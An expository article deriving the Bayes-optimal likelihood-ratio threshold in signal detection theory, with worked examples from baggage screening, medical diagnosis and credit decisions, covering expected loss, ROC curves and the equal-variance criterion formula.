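# Deriving the Bayes-optimal likelihood-ratio threshold in signal detection theory

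## Two states, two actions and noisy evidence

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence. An observer, who may be a person, a machine or a committee, must decide whether something is present, such as a tumour on a scan, a faint tone in a noisy recording or a weapon in a bag. The theory grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, and researchers now apply it to perception, memory, medical diagnosis and airport security. Its central result is a rule for when uncertain evidence justifies acting as if a danger is present. The evidence must be more probable if the danger is present than if it is absent, by a factor that is large enough given how rare the danger is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

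A screener looks at an X-ray image of a suitcase for a few seconds, then either lets the bag go or holds it for a second inspection, usually a test for traces of explosive and a search by hand (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*). The bag either contains a prohibited item or does not, so the two states and two actions give four possible outcomes.

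| State of the bag | Screener searches it | Screener lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited item inside (danger present) | Hit | Miss |
| No prohibited item (danger absent) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Detection theorists call the first state "signal" and the second "noise". The columns of the table are the screener's actions, not beliefs, so a screener can sensibly search a bag while thinking it probably holds nothing dangerous. The two errors also differ greatly in seriousness. Landy points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that a false alarm leads to a closer search and an annoyed passenger, whereas a miss can end in an attempt to blow up the plane.

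### Overlapping evidence

Even an attentive screener with good equipment makes both kinds of mistake, because some harmless bags look more suspicious on the monitor than some dangerous ones. A knife lying flat has a clear outline, but seen edge-on it is a thin line among other thin lines. The theory represents whatever the observer notices as a single number, the strength of the evidence for danger. This number tends to be higher when danger is present, but it varies between occasions even when the state is the same. Landy attributes the variation partly to the world (fog, viewpoint, the randomness of light) and partly to the observer, whose nerve cells respond differently to identical stimuli.

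*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses pressure in the eye as evidence of glaucoma. In its simplified illustration, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes have pressures from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. Suppose a doctor treats every eye above some cut point. A cut at 40 spares all the normal eyes but misses every diseased eye with a lower reading. A cut at 10 catches all the diseased eyes but also sends most of the normal ones for treatment. Any cut in between produces some errors of both kinds, and moving it reduces one kind while increasing the other. Reducing both at once requires better evidence, with less overlap between the two distributions.

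Two probabilities describe how an observer performs with a given cut point. The hit rate is the probability of acting when danger is present, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of acting when danger is absent. In the larger of two experiments by Sterchi and colleagues, professional screeners judged 128 X-ray images of real passenger bags, half of which contained a gun, a knife, a bomb or explosive material. The 122 screeners in the analysis had an average hit rate of 70% and an average false-alarm rate of 7%, so on average they missed 30% of the dangerous bags and passed 93% of the harmless ones.

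The hit rate is a fraction of the dangerous bags, and the false-alarm rate is a fraction of the harmless ones. The proportion of dangerous bags in the whole pile doesn't enter either calculation, so an experimenter can measure both rates on a set in which half the bags contain weapons, a far higher proportion than at any airport. Human observers, however, behave differently when targets are very rare. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that rarity lowers detection by shifting screeners' tendency to respond. Rates measured in the laboratory may therefore not hold at an airport. Many airports insert stored images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real luggage, partly to make targets more frequent and partly to measure how many the screeners find.

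### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

The likelihood ratio, written Λ, measures how strongly a screener's response to a bag indicates danger or safety. It is the probability of the evidence if danger is present, divided by the probability of the same evidence if danger is absent. For an alarm, Λ is 70% divided by 7%, or 10, so an alarm is ten times as probable with a dangerous bag as with a harmless one. For no alarm, Λ is 30% divided by 93%, or about 0.32, which is fairly weak evidence of safety. Evidence with a Λ of exactly 1 would not change an onlooker's estimate of the danger.

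The same definition applies to a graded reading such as eye pressure, where the likelihood ratio is the height of the diseased curve at that reading divided by the height of the normal curve at the same reading. In the glaucoma illustration, the ratio is about 2 at a pressure of 30 and about one half at 20.

The likelihood ratio measures what the evidence contributes. Judging the bag also requires the prior odds against danger, which are the probability that danger is absent divided by the probability that it is present, before anyone has seen the evidence. If one bag in a hundred contains a prohibited item, the prior odds against danger are 99 to 1. The posterior odds against danger are the same ratio recalculated to take the evidence into account.

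Bayes' rule connects the two. Write *e* for the evidence and read the vertical bar as "given":

P(danger | *e*) = P(*e* | danger) × P(danger) / P(*e*)

P(no danger | *e*) = P(*e* | no danger) × P(no danger) / P(*e*)

Dividing the second line by the first removes P(*e*), the overall probability of the evidence, which is often the hardest term to estimate. What remains is short:

**posterior odds against danger = prior odds against danger ÷ Λ**

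Many textbooks state the same rule using odds in favour instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the odds of a hypothesis after the evidence as the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

The rule is easier to follow with whole-number counts. This example uses 10,000 bags, of which 100 contain a prohibited item, and assumes that screeners perform as they did in the experiment. The proportion of bags with a prohibited item is made up and far too high for an airport.

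| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited item | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| No prohibited item | 693 | 9,207 | 9,900 |
| Total | 763 | 9,237 | 10,000 |

Of the 763 bags that set off an alarm, 70 are dangerous. That is about 9%, or odds of 693 to 70 (9.9 to 1) against. The formula gives the same odds, since 99 divided by 10 is 9.9. Among the bags that pass without an alarm, 30 in 9,237 are dangerous, or about one in 300. An alarm greatly raises the probability of danger, from 1% to 9%, but the bag is still probably harmless.

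*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites meta-analytic estimates that about 4% of people solve problems of this kind when the figures are percentages, and about 24% when they are counts. One explanation for the difference is that counts keep the rare and common cases on the same scale, so the reader can see 70 true alarms among 693 false ones.

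The imbalance is far greater at real airports. In 2024 the US Transportation Security Administration intercepted 6,678 firearms at checkpoints, or 7.4 for every million people it screened (TSA, 2025). In its review of the same year the TSA (2025) counted over 2 billion carry-on items, or roughly three firearms per million items. This rate leaves out undetected guns, as well as knives and explosives, so it is only a rough guide to the prior. Still, it puts the prior odds against a firearm near 300,000 to 1, and an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 10 lowers them to about 30,000 to 1. Ten million items would include some 33 guns. Screeners with the laboratory rates would stop 23 of them, along with about 700,000 harmless items.

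### Evidence, probability and action

Readers very often confuse two of the probabilities in the figures so far. In the table of 10,000 bags, the probability of an alarm given a prohibited item is 70%, while the probability of a prohibited item given an alarm is 9%. Both are based on the same 70 bags, but the first is their share of all bags with a prohibited item and the second is their share of all alarms.

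Death statistics give an example without a test or detector. Using US figures for 2000, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that 57% of the people who died that year were aged 75 or over, while only about 8% of the people in that age group died. Those two numbers are hard to confuse, but in medicine people often make the equivalent mistake, and it has consequences. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* uses counts to present a standard breast-screening problem, in which 80 of 100 women with cancer have a positive mammogram, and so do 950 of 9,900 women without it. A woman who hears that the test "detects 80% of cancers" may take her positive result to mean an 80% chance of cancer, when the chance is actually 80 in 1,030, a little under 8%.

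A probability alone doesn't settle whether to act. A 9% chance that a suitcase contains a prohibited item justifies opening it but not evacuating the terminal. Swets and colleagues describe a 1980s survey in which medical directors of AIDS counselling and testing centres said how probable an infection would have to be before they took various steps. A quarter would discuss reduced life expectancy with a patient whose probability of infection exceeded 15%, while half would wait until it reached 95% or more. These directors could have agreed about a patient's test result and probability of infection and still have acted differently, because they attached different weights to alarming a healthy patient and to leaving an infected one uninformed. Any threshold for action implies some such weighting, even if the person who sets it hasn't worked it out, and the optimal threshold is the one that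 fits the actual costs and prior odds.

### Discrimination, threshold and the ROC curve

Two observers can therefore differ in how well they tell dangerous bags from harmless ones and, separately, in how readily they search. A high hit rate could come from either, since someone who searched every bag would have hit and false-alarm rates of 100% without any skill at telling the bags apart.

The smaller experiment by Sterchi and colleagues separates the two. They asked 31 screeners to judge some images as they would at work and others under a stricter instruction to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. They excluded the ten screeners who hardly changed their behaviour, because they wanted to see what happens when people do shift. Among the other 21, the hit rate for weapons familiar from training rose from 79% to 90%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 9%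 to 25%. Eye-tracking suggested that the change was mainly in the decision, because the screeners' gaze landed on the weapons about as often under both instructions, although they took longer over each image under the stricter one.

Half the weapons in the experiment were of types the screeners had not seen in training. Under the ordinary instruction, screeners detected 58% of these and 79% of the familiar ones, with the same 9% false-alarm rate. The threshold is the same in both cases, but unfamiliar weapons produce evidence that overlaps more with the evidence from harmless bags, so the screeners discriminate less well.

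Someone who sees only an alarm needs to know what threshold produced it, because changing the threshold changes how strong the alarm is as evidence. For familiar weapons, the likelihood ratio of an alarm was 79/9, or about 8.8, under the ordinary instruction. When the screeners became readier to search, it fell to 90/25, or 3.6. The X-ray images were just as informative as before, but the screeners now raised alarms on weaker evidence as well as strong, so an alarm was weaker evidence of a weapon on average.

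The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name from electronic signal detection, shows both discrimination and threshold. It plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each possible threshold. A very strict observer, who almost never acts, is near the bottom left corner, where both rates are close to zero. As the threshold becomes more lenient, the point moves up and to the right, reaching the top right corner when the observer acts every time. If the observer cannot discriminate at all, the two rates are always equal and the curve is a straight diagonal. Better discrimination moves the curve towards the top left corner, where the observer catches every danger and raises no false alarms.

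A single point is not enough to draw the curve, and even two points can be hard to interpret. Swets and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who calls for further examination whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5%. This threshold catches 80 of every 100 cancers but also flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering it to 2% raises those figures to 95 and 50. Without the curve, someone who saw only these two pairs of numbers could not tell whether they came from one radiologist using two thresholds or from two radiologists of unequal skill. Researchers usually collect several points in a single session by asking observers how confident they are in each judgment. They first count only the most confident alarms as a "yes", then include the fairly confident ones, and so on down the scale, with each step giving another point.

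On such a graph, the familiar weapons in the screening experiment give one point at 9% false alarms and 79% hits, and another at 25% false alarms and 90% hits. The unfamiliar weapons give points at the same false-alarm rates but with lower hit rates, 58% and 71%. Telling the screeners to be more suspicious moved them along a curve, and their curve was lower for unfamiliar weapons.

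## Deriving the threshold from expected loss

When supervisors tell screeners to be more suspicious, the screeners find more weapons but also open more harmless bags. Whether the airport is better off depends on how many bags are dangerous and how bad each kind of mistake is. Decision theorists combine these quantities in a rule's expected loss, which is the average loss it would produce over many similar cases. The rule with the lowest expected loss is to act whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold called the optimal beta (β*). This threshold equals the prior odds against danger multiplied by the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a miss.

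### Reducing four outcome costs to two

The derivation starts with a loss for each of the four outcomes: L(hit), L(miss), L(false alarm) and L(correct rejection). The losses can be in any unit, and a gain counts as a negative loss. Correct actions may have losses too. Suppose an inspector must decide whether to withdraw a system from service, with the following losses.

| State of the system | Withdraw it (act) | Leave it in service |
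|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Hit: 5 | Miss: 105 |
| Safe | False alarm: 1 | Correct rejection: 0 |

A hit has a loss of 5 because someone has to repair the dangerous system. The inspector chooses the column but has no influence over the row, so the choice can only affect the difference between the two entries in whichever row applies. Those differences are the miss cost and the false-alarm cost:

C_M = L(miss) − L(hit) = 105 − 5 = 100

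C_FA = L(false alarm) − L(correct rejection) = 1 − 0 = 1

Adding the same amount to both losses in one row of the table leaves both differences unchanged. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, use this fact to replace any table of four losses with one in which both correct outcomes have zero loss.

Such tables are easy to get wrong. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, criticises one that came with a well-known set of German credit data. It assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer, 5 to approving a customer who defaults, and 0 to each correct decision. But a refused applicant brings the bank the same cash flow whether or not he would have repaid, so consistent accounts would record both refusals as 0 and a good loan as a gain of 1. Elkan compares two groups of four applicants. The bank loses 4 units on a group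 with one applicant in each cell of the table and gains 4 on a group of four good loans. The difference is 8, but the published table puts it at 6.

The two tables are equivalent, however, for choosing which loans to refuse. If default is the danger and refusal is the action, C_M is 5 and C_FA is 1 in both. The published table is misleading only for comparing groups with different proportions of good and bad customers. Counting the lost profit twice, as a cost of refusing a good customer and again as a gain from accepting one, would be a worse mistake because it would double C_FA and make the bank too ready to lend.

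Changing the unit of loss multiplies both differences by the same number, so only their ratio affects the decision. The loss from a false alarm is often a convenient unit, and using it sets C_FA to 1.

### Comparing the two actions on the evidence in hand

The first derivation takes one piece of evidence, *e*, and asks which action has the lower expected loss now that the observer has seen it. Each action has two possible outcomes, and the posterior probabilities give their weights:

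Expected loss of acting = L(hit) × P(danger | *e*) + L(false alarm) × P(no danger | *e*)

Expected loss of not acting = L(miss) × P(danger | *e*) + L(correct rejection) × P(no danger | *e*)

Acting is better when the first line is smaller than the second. Subtracting L(hit) × P(danger | *e*) and L(correct rejection) × P(no danger | *e*) from both sides of that inequality leaves only the two cost differences:

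C_FA × P(no danger | *e*) < C_M × P(danger | *e*)

The left side is the expected cost of a needless action and the right side is the expected cost of a harmful omission. The observer should act when the first is smaller. Dividing both sides by C_FA and by P(danger | *e*) turns the probabilities into odds:

posterior odds against danger < C_M / C_FA

By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds against danger are the prior odds against danger divided by Λ. Substituting this, then multiplying both sides by Λ and by C_FA / C_M, gives the threshold:

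**act when Λ > prior odds against danger × C_FA / C_M**

The right-hand side is β*. The steps multiply and divide only by positive numbers, so the inequality keeps its direction. Λ is infinite for evidence that can occur only when danger is present, so the observer should act, and zero for evidence that can occur only when danger is absent, so the observer should not.

At an airport, the two factors in β* have large, opposing effects. As Landy observes, the rarity of weapons raises the threshold, whereas the harm from a miss lowers it. An alarm lowered the odds against a firearm only from about 300,000 to 1 to about 30,000 to 1, so searching after an alarm is worthwhile only if the loss from missing a firearm is more than 30,000 times the loss from searching a harmless bag. If a search takes two minutes, 30,000 searches take 1,000 hours. If that ratio of losses exceeded about 930,000, opening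 every bag would be worthwhile, because the risk of a firearm would justify a search even without an alarm.

Since β* is a product, a change in one factor can offset a change in the other. Halving the prior odds against danger has the same effect as doubling the miss cost. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) express this in terms of the product of each state's prior probability and error cost. The optimal rule stays the same as long as the ratio of the two products does. So someone who observes only a person's choices can't tell whether she thinks danger is likely or misses are terrible. A β* of 0.49 could come from a 2% prior and a miss 100 times as costly as a false alarm, or from a 67% prior and equal costs.

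### Choosing the region in which to act

The second derivation considers the whole rule at once, before any evidence arrives. A rule divides the possible observations into two sets, those that lead to action and those that do not. Call the first set A. The hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F, are then the probabilities that the evidence falls in A in the two states. Averaging over both states and both actions gives the total expected loss:

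Total = P(danger) × [L(hit) × H + L(miss) × (1 − H)] + P(no danger) × [L(false alarm) × F + L(correct rejection) × (1 − F)]

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain H and F gives:

Total = P(danger) × L(miss) + P(no danger) × L(correct rejection) − P(danger) × C_M × H + P(no danger) × C_FA × F

The first two terms are the expected loss of never acting. They contain neither H nor F, so they don't depend on A. The third term is the reduction in expected loss from hits, and the fourth is the increase from false alarms.

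For evidence on a continuous scale, H and F are areas under the two probability curves. Write f(*e* | danger) for the height of the danger curve at *e*, and f(*e* | no danger) for the height of the other. H is then the integral of the first over A, and F is the integral of the second. Because both integrals cover the same region, they combine into one:

Total = expected loss of never acting + ∫ g(*e*) d*e*, taken over A

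g(*e*) = P(no danger) × C_FA × f(*e* | no danger) − P(danger) × C_M × f(*e* | danger)

Each point in A adds its own g(*e*) to the total, independently of every other point. To make the total as small as possible, one includes all the points where g is negative and leaves out all those where it is positive. The points to include are those where

P(danger) × C_M × f(*e* | danger) > P(no danger) × C_FA × f(*e* | no danger)

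Dividing both sides by P(danger) × C_M × f(*e* | no danger) gives Λ > β*, the same rule as before.

Textbooks arrange this argument in different ways. *Classical Detection and Estimation Theory* (Van Trees, 2001) starts with the loss from always acting, then finds the observations for which not acting would lower it. *Introduction to Detection Theory* (Nowak, 2011) writes one integral for each action and assigns each observation to the action with the smaller integrand. An older version, which *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data* (Tanner) credits to Fox, finds the region that maximises the hit rate minus a weight times the false-alarm rate. When the weight is β*, this is the same as minimising expected loss, because errors contribute P(danger) × C_M × (1 − H + β* × F) to that loss.

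The two derivations agree because they compare the same quantities. By Bayes' rule, P(danger) × f(*e* | danger) equals P(danger | *e*) × f(*e*), where f(*e*) is the overall density of the evidence. The same holds for "no danger". So g(*e*) is the difference between the two sides of the first derivation's inequality, multiplied by f(*e*). The second derivation adds up, over all cases, the same difference that the first uses for a single case.

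It also follows that no other rule does better. Suppose a rule acts on a different region, B. Acting on evidence outside A, where g is zero or positive, raises the total or leaves it unchanged. Failing to act on evidence inside A raises the total, because g is negative there and acting would have reduced the loss. Tossing a coin to choose the action cannot help either, because for any given evidence the resulting expected loss lies between the expected losses of the two actions.

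Carnegie Mellon University's *Predictions and Decision Theory* (2022) has a shorter proof that covers any number of states and actions. If a strategy always chooses the action with the lowest expected loss given the evidence, any other strategy has an expected loss at least as high for every possible observation. The other strategy's expected loss averaged over all observations is therefore also at least as high.

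Neither derivation requires the evidence to be a single number or A to be everything above a cut point. Van Trees allows an observation to consist of any number of measurements, which the likelihood ratio always reduces to one number. In one of his examples, the two states produce readings with the same average but different spreads. If danger produces the wider spread, readings far from the average in either direction favour danger. For a single reading, the optimal rule is then to act on very low and very high values and hold back in the middle, so A has two separate parts.

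Λ also depends only on the evidence and the two distributions, not on the prior or the costs. Van Trees considers this important in practice because the priors and costs are often "merely educated guesses". An engineer can build the apparatus that computes Λ and leave the threshold adjustable, so a hospital and an airport that disagree about costs could use the same detector at different settings.

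### The cutoff on posterior probability

Many people find it more natural to ask how probable danger must be before they should act. To answer this, write *p* for P(danger | *e*), so that the probability of no danger is 1 − *p*. The inequality from the first derivation becomes

C_FA × (1 − *p*) < C_M × *p*

Adding C_FA × *p* to both sides and dividing by C_FA + C_M gives

**act when P(danger | *e*) > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)**

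If a miss and a false alarm carry equal losses, the cutoff is 50%. If the loss from a miss is nine times as large, the cutoff is 10%. If it is 100 times as large, the cutoff is 1/101, or about 0.99%, so the observer should act even when the danger has only a 1% chance of being present.

The formula can also be used to infer relative costs from a chosen cutoff. The directors of AIDS testing centres, for example, chose very different cutoffs for discussing reduced life expectancy. If a director's cutoff of 15% was optimal for her own costs, she regarded leaving an infected patient uninformed as about 5.7 times as bad as alarming a healthy one. By the same reasoning, a director with a cutoff of 95% regarded alarming a healthy patient as 19 times as bad as leaving an infected one uninformed.

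The prior doesn't appear in this cost cutoff because the cutoff is compared with the posterior probability, which already includes the prior. β* does include the prior, so it is compared with the likelihood ratio. Comparing β* with the posterior probability or posterior odds would count the prior twice.

The posterior must also rest on the right prior. A computer program that estimates probabilities usually learns them from labelled examples, and its output reflects the proportion of dangerous cases among those examples. Elkan derives a correction for when that proportion is different in actual use, provided that dangerous cases look the same there as in the examples, and safe cases do too. Suppose half the examples were dangerous, and the program gives a new case a 30% probability of danger. The evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 30/70, or 0.43. If only 2% of cases in actual use are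 dangerous, the corrected probability is about 0.87%. If a miss carries 100 times the loss of a false alarm, the cutoff is 0.99%, so the original 30% is far above it and the corrected probability is just below it.

### A rare danger and a costly miss

Return to the inspector, for whom a miss is 100 times as costly as a false alarm, and suppose that 2% of systems are dangerous. The prior odds against danger are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. The threshold is

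β* = 49 × 1/100 = 0.49

Before the inspector has any evidence, Λ is 1, which exceeds the threshold of 0.49. Equivalently, the prior probability of 2% is above the posterior cutoff of 0.99%. An inspector with no evidence should therefore withdraw every system, although 98% of them are safe.

Suppose a test has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16, and a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 20/95, or about 0.21. Since 16 is above the threshold of 0.49 and 0.21 is below it, the inspector should withdraw the systems that test positive and leave the others in service.

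The posterior probabilities give the same answer. A positive result lowers the odds against danger from 49 to 1 to about 3.1 to 1, a 24.6% probability of danger. The expected loss, measured in false alarms, is then 24.6 for leaving the system in service and 0.75 for withdrawing it. A negative result raises the odds to about 233 to 1, a 0.43% probability of danger. The expected loss is then 0.43 for leaving the system in service and nearly 1 for withdrawing it.

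With two possible test results and two actions, there are only four fixed rules, including two that ignore the result. The following table applies each rule to 10,000 systems, of which 200 are dangerous. Losses are in units of one false alarm.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Expected loss per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 0 | 9,800 | 0.98 |
| Never act | 200 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Act on a positive result | 40 | 490 | 0.449 |
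| Act on a negative result | 160 | 9,310 | 2.531 |

Following the test produces 40 misses, with a loss of 4,000 units, and 490 false alarms, with a loss of 490. The total is 4,490 units across 10,000 systems, an expected loss of 0.449 per system. These figures count only the loss that errors add. If repairing a dangerous system has a loss of 5, as in the table of four losses, the expected loss of every rule rises by 0.10, and the differences between the rules stay the same.

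The test is useful only when its result is negative, because the inspector would have withdrawn every system without it. He can now keep the 9,350 systems that test negative in service. Of these, 9,310 are safe and would have been false alarms, and 40 are misses. The net gain is 5,310 units, or 0.531 per system, so the inspector should be willing to pay up to 0.531 units per test. A perfect test would be worth 0.98 units.

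Another test might have the same false-alarm rate but a hit rate of only 50%. A positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 10, and a negative result would have a ratio of 50/95, or 0.53. Both are above the threshold of 0.49, so the inspector should withdraw the system whatever the result, which makes the test worthless for this decision. Withdrawing only the systems that test positive would have an expected loss of 1.049 per system, more than the 0.98 from withdrawing everything.

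### Assumptions behind the rule

Both derivations assume that the world is in one of two states, although real dangers often come in degrees. They also allow only two actions. Van Trees notes that one could allow a third response, "don't know", but he requires a choice between the two each time. If the inspector could order a second test before deciding, he would need to compare three expected losses instead of two.

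Both error costs must be positive, meaning that the wrong action is worse than the right one in each state. Elkan calls these the "reasonableness" conditions and works out what happens if one fails. If acting does no harm when there is no danger and helps when there is, the best policy is always to act. If acting doesn't help when there is danger and does harm when there isn't, the best policy is never to act. In either case, the evidence doesn't affect the best action, so there is no threshold to find.

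A single fixed β* also requires the error costs to be independent of the evidence once the state is known. Credit card fraud breaks this assumption, because the size of a payment is part of the evidence and affects the cost of a mistake. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment benefits the bank by $20 and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a $100 payment, C_M is $120 and C_FA is $22, so the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud exceeds 15.5%. For a $1,000 payment, the cutoff falls to 3.8%. The first derivation still works for each payment with that payment's costs, but the threshold now varies with the size of the payment.

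The observer must also know the prior and both evidence distributions. An error in the prior does not affect the expected loss if it leaves the decision unchanged. With the 80% test and a miss causing 100 times the loss of a false alarm, following the test is the best rule for any prior between about 0.06% and 4.5%. Outside that range, a mistake about the prior can greatly increase the expected loss. Van Trees shows that if the rule stays fixed while the true probability of danger changes, the expected loss is linear in that probability. Here it is 20 times the probability of danger plus 0.05 times the probability of safety. If 10% of systems were dangerous, an inspector who still followed the test would have an expected loss of 2.045 per system, compared with 0.90 if he withdrew every system.

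The priors and distributions must also stay the same whichever rule the observer adopts. Material from Carnegie Mellon University states this assumption explicitly and leaves the cases in which it fails for later. An airport that searches more bags may deter some smugglers, which lowers the prior, and may lead others to hide weapons better, which changes the distribution of evidence from dangerous bags. The rule that is best for today's passengers might therefore perform poorly over a year.

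The derivations minimise expected loss. This suits rules that an organisation will apply across a large population, where the average loss determines the total. Carnegie Mellon University lists alternatives, including the median loss, the maximum loss and the loss that only one case in a hundred exceeds. Each can favour a different rule. Decision theory doesn't supply the losses, so someone has to judge how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

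### Ties and discrete evidence

When Λ equals β*, both actions have the same expected loss, so the observer may choose either. Van Trees assigns ties to acting, while the rule here assigns them to not acting. Ties usually have zero probability when the evidence is continuous, but they can occur more often when it takes only a few values.

The second derivation also works for discrete evidence if sums replace the integrals and probabilities replace the heights of the curves. Van Trees uses counts of random events as an example. Suppose the inspector has a counter that registers an average of one event per minute from a safe system and three from a dangerous one. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events, the likelihood ratio for *n* events in a minute is 3ⁿ/*e*², where *e* is here the mathematical constant 2.718 and *e*² is about 7.39. The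 next table keeps the 2% prior and the 100-to-1 costs.

| Events in one minute | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe | Λ | Change in expected loss from acting on this count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 36.8% | 0.14 | +0.261 |
| 1 | 14.9% | 36.8% | 0.41 | +0.062 |
| 2 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 1.22 | −0.268 |
| 3 | 22.4% | 6.1% | 3.65 | −0.388 |
| 4 or more | 35.3% | 1.9% | 18.6 | −0.687 |

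The last column is the discrete version of g. Never acting has an expected loss of 2.00, and acting on a given count adds that count's entry to the loss. Acting only on the three counts with negative entries lowers the expected loss to 0.657. These are also the counts whose likelihood ratio exceeds 0.49, so the inspector should act when there are two or more events.

Because Λ jumps from 0.41 to 1.22 between one event and two, every β* between those values gives the same rule. The inspector could misjudge the miss cost by a factor of two in one direction, or by a small margin in the other, and still make the same decision. The exact threshold often matters less when the evidence is coarse, but coarse evidence omits information that a finer measurement would keep.

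### Inverted odds and cost ratios

The formula is easy to invert by mistake, partly because authors use different conventions. Landy calls the probability of no signal divided by the probability of a signal the "prior odds", while authors who work with odds in favour of danger use the reciprocal. Elkan, like Ling and Sheng, puts actions in the rows of a cost table and states in the columns, whereas the tables here do the opposite. Mixing up the two layouts swaps the miss and the false alarm.

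In the inspector's case, using the odds in favour of danger gives a threshold of 1/49 × 1/100, or about 0.0002. The inspector would then withdraw every system, even after a negative test, which raises the expected loss from 0.449 to 0.98. Inverting only the cost ratio gives a threshold of 49 × 100, or 4,900. He would then leave every system in service, even after a positive test, at an expected loss of 2.00.

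Making both mistakes at once gives a threshold of 100/49, or about 2.04. This error is harder to notice because the test results of 16 and 0.21 still fall on either side of the threshold, so the inspector makes the right decision in every tested case. But if the test is unavailable, Λ is 1, and under the inverted rule he leaves every system in service when he should withdraw them all.

Changing one quantity at a time exposes all of these errors. Raising the cost of a miss should lower β*, and making the danger rarer should raise it. Doubling the inspector's miss cost from 100 to 200 false alarms lowers β* from 0.49 to 0.245. Reducing the prior from 2% to 1% instead raises β* from 0.49 to 0.99.

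## The threshold on an evidence scale and on the ROC curve

β* is a threshold on the likelihood ratio, but few observers ever see a likelihood ratio. A doctor reads a pressure, and a screener has a sense of how suspicious a bag looks. To apply the rule, they need to know which reading has a likelihood ratio of β*. That reading is the optimal criterion. A criterion, written c, is a cut point on the evidence scale above which the observer acts. On an ROC curve, the optimal criterion corresponds to the point where the slope of the curve equals β*.

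### From β* to a criterion

The standard model assumes that the evidence is normally distributed in each state, with the same standard deviation in both and a higher mean when danger is present. The sensitivity index, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two means in units of that standard deviation. If d′ is zero, the two distributions coincide and the evidence cannot distinguish the two states.

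Shifting or stretching the scale changes neither the likelihood ratios nor the hit and false-alarm rates, as Landy points out. One can therefore put zero at the mean of the no-danger distribution and use its standard deviation as the unit. The danger distribution then has its mean at d′. For a reading *x*, the heights of the two curves are

f(*x* | no danger) = exp(−*x*²/2) / √(2π)

f(*x* | danger) = exp(−(*x* − d′)²/2) / √(2π)

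Dividing the second by the first cancels the square roots, and taking the natural logarithm cancels the *x*² terms:

ln Λ(*x*) = d′*x* − d′²/2

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a straight line that rises with *x*, so "act when Λ exceeds β*" is the same rule as "act when *x* exceeds c". Setting ln Λ equal to ln β* and solving for *x* gives the optimal criterion:

**c = d′/2 + ln(β*) / d′**

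The first term is the neutral point, halfway between the two means, where the curves cross and Λ is 1. The second term is the criterion's shift from that point. Some authors measure the criterion from the neutral point instead, which leaves only the second term, so a published value of c is hard to interpret without knowing which zero point was used.

Suppose the inspector's test gives a graded score with a d′ of 2, instead of a positive or negative result. The prior probability of danger is still 2%, and a miss is still 100 times as bad as a false alarm. β* is therefore 0.49, and its logarithm is −0.713. The optimal criterion is 1 − 0.713/2, or about 0.64.

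A d′ of 2 is realistic. Under the equal-variance model, d′ equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z(*p*) is the value below which a proportion *p* of the standard normal distribution lies. The airport screeners with an average hit rate of 70% and an average false-alarm rate of 7% had a d′ of 0.52 − (−1.48), or 2.0.

### Priors and costs add

Because β* is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and the criterion splits into three parts:

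c = d′/2 + ln(prior odds against danger) / d′ + ln(C_FA / C_M) / d′

For the inspector, the neutral point is 1.00. The rarity of danger raises the criterion by 1.95, and the cost of a miss lowers it by 2.30, which brings it to 0.64. The two shifts don't depend on each other, so with a d′ of 2, doubling the cost of a miss lowers the criterion by 0.35 whether the danger is common or rare.

The final shift is modest because two large shifts in opposite directions largely cancel, and leaving out either one more than doubles the expected loss. With both included, the expected loss is 0.43 per system. An inspector who considered only the rarity of danger would set the criterion at 2.95 and miss 83% of the dangerous systems, for an expected loss of 1.66. One who considered only the costs of errors would set it at −1.30 and withdraw 90% of the safe systems, for an expected loss of 0.89. Withdrawing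 every system without looking at the score has an expected loss of 0.98, which is lower than that of the inspector who uses the score but ignores the costs.

Under this formula, a larger penalty for false alarms raises the criterion. Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, state that it lowers the criterion. Their formula has a sign error, adding the value of a false alarm, which is negative, instead of subtracting it.

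### Weaker detectors need larger shifts

The shift is ln(β*) divided by d′, so it is larger for a weaker detector. Moving one standard deviation along the scale multiplies the likelihood ratio by exp(d′), which is 7.4 when d′ is 2 but only 1.6 when d′ is 0.5. So with the weaker detector, the observer has to move much further from the neutral point before the likelihood ratio falls from 1 to 0.49.

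| d′ | Neutral point | Optimal c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.18 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 0.956 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.21 | 88.7% | 58.4% | 0.798 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 91.3% | 26.0% | 0.430 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.26 | 95.9% | 10.3% | 0.184 |

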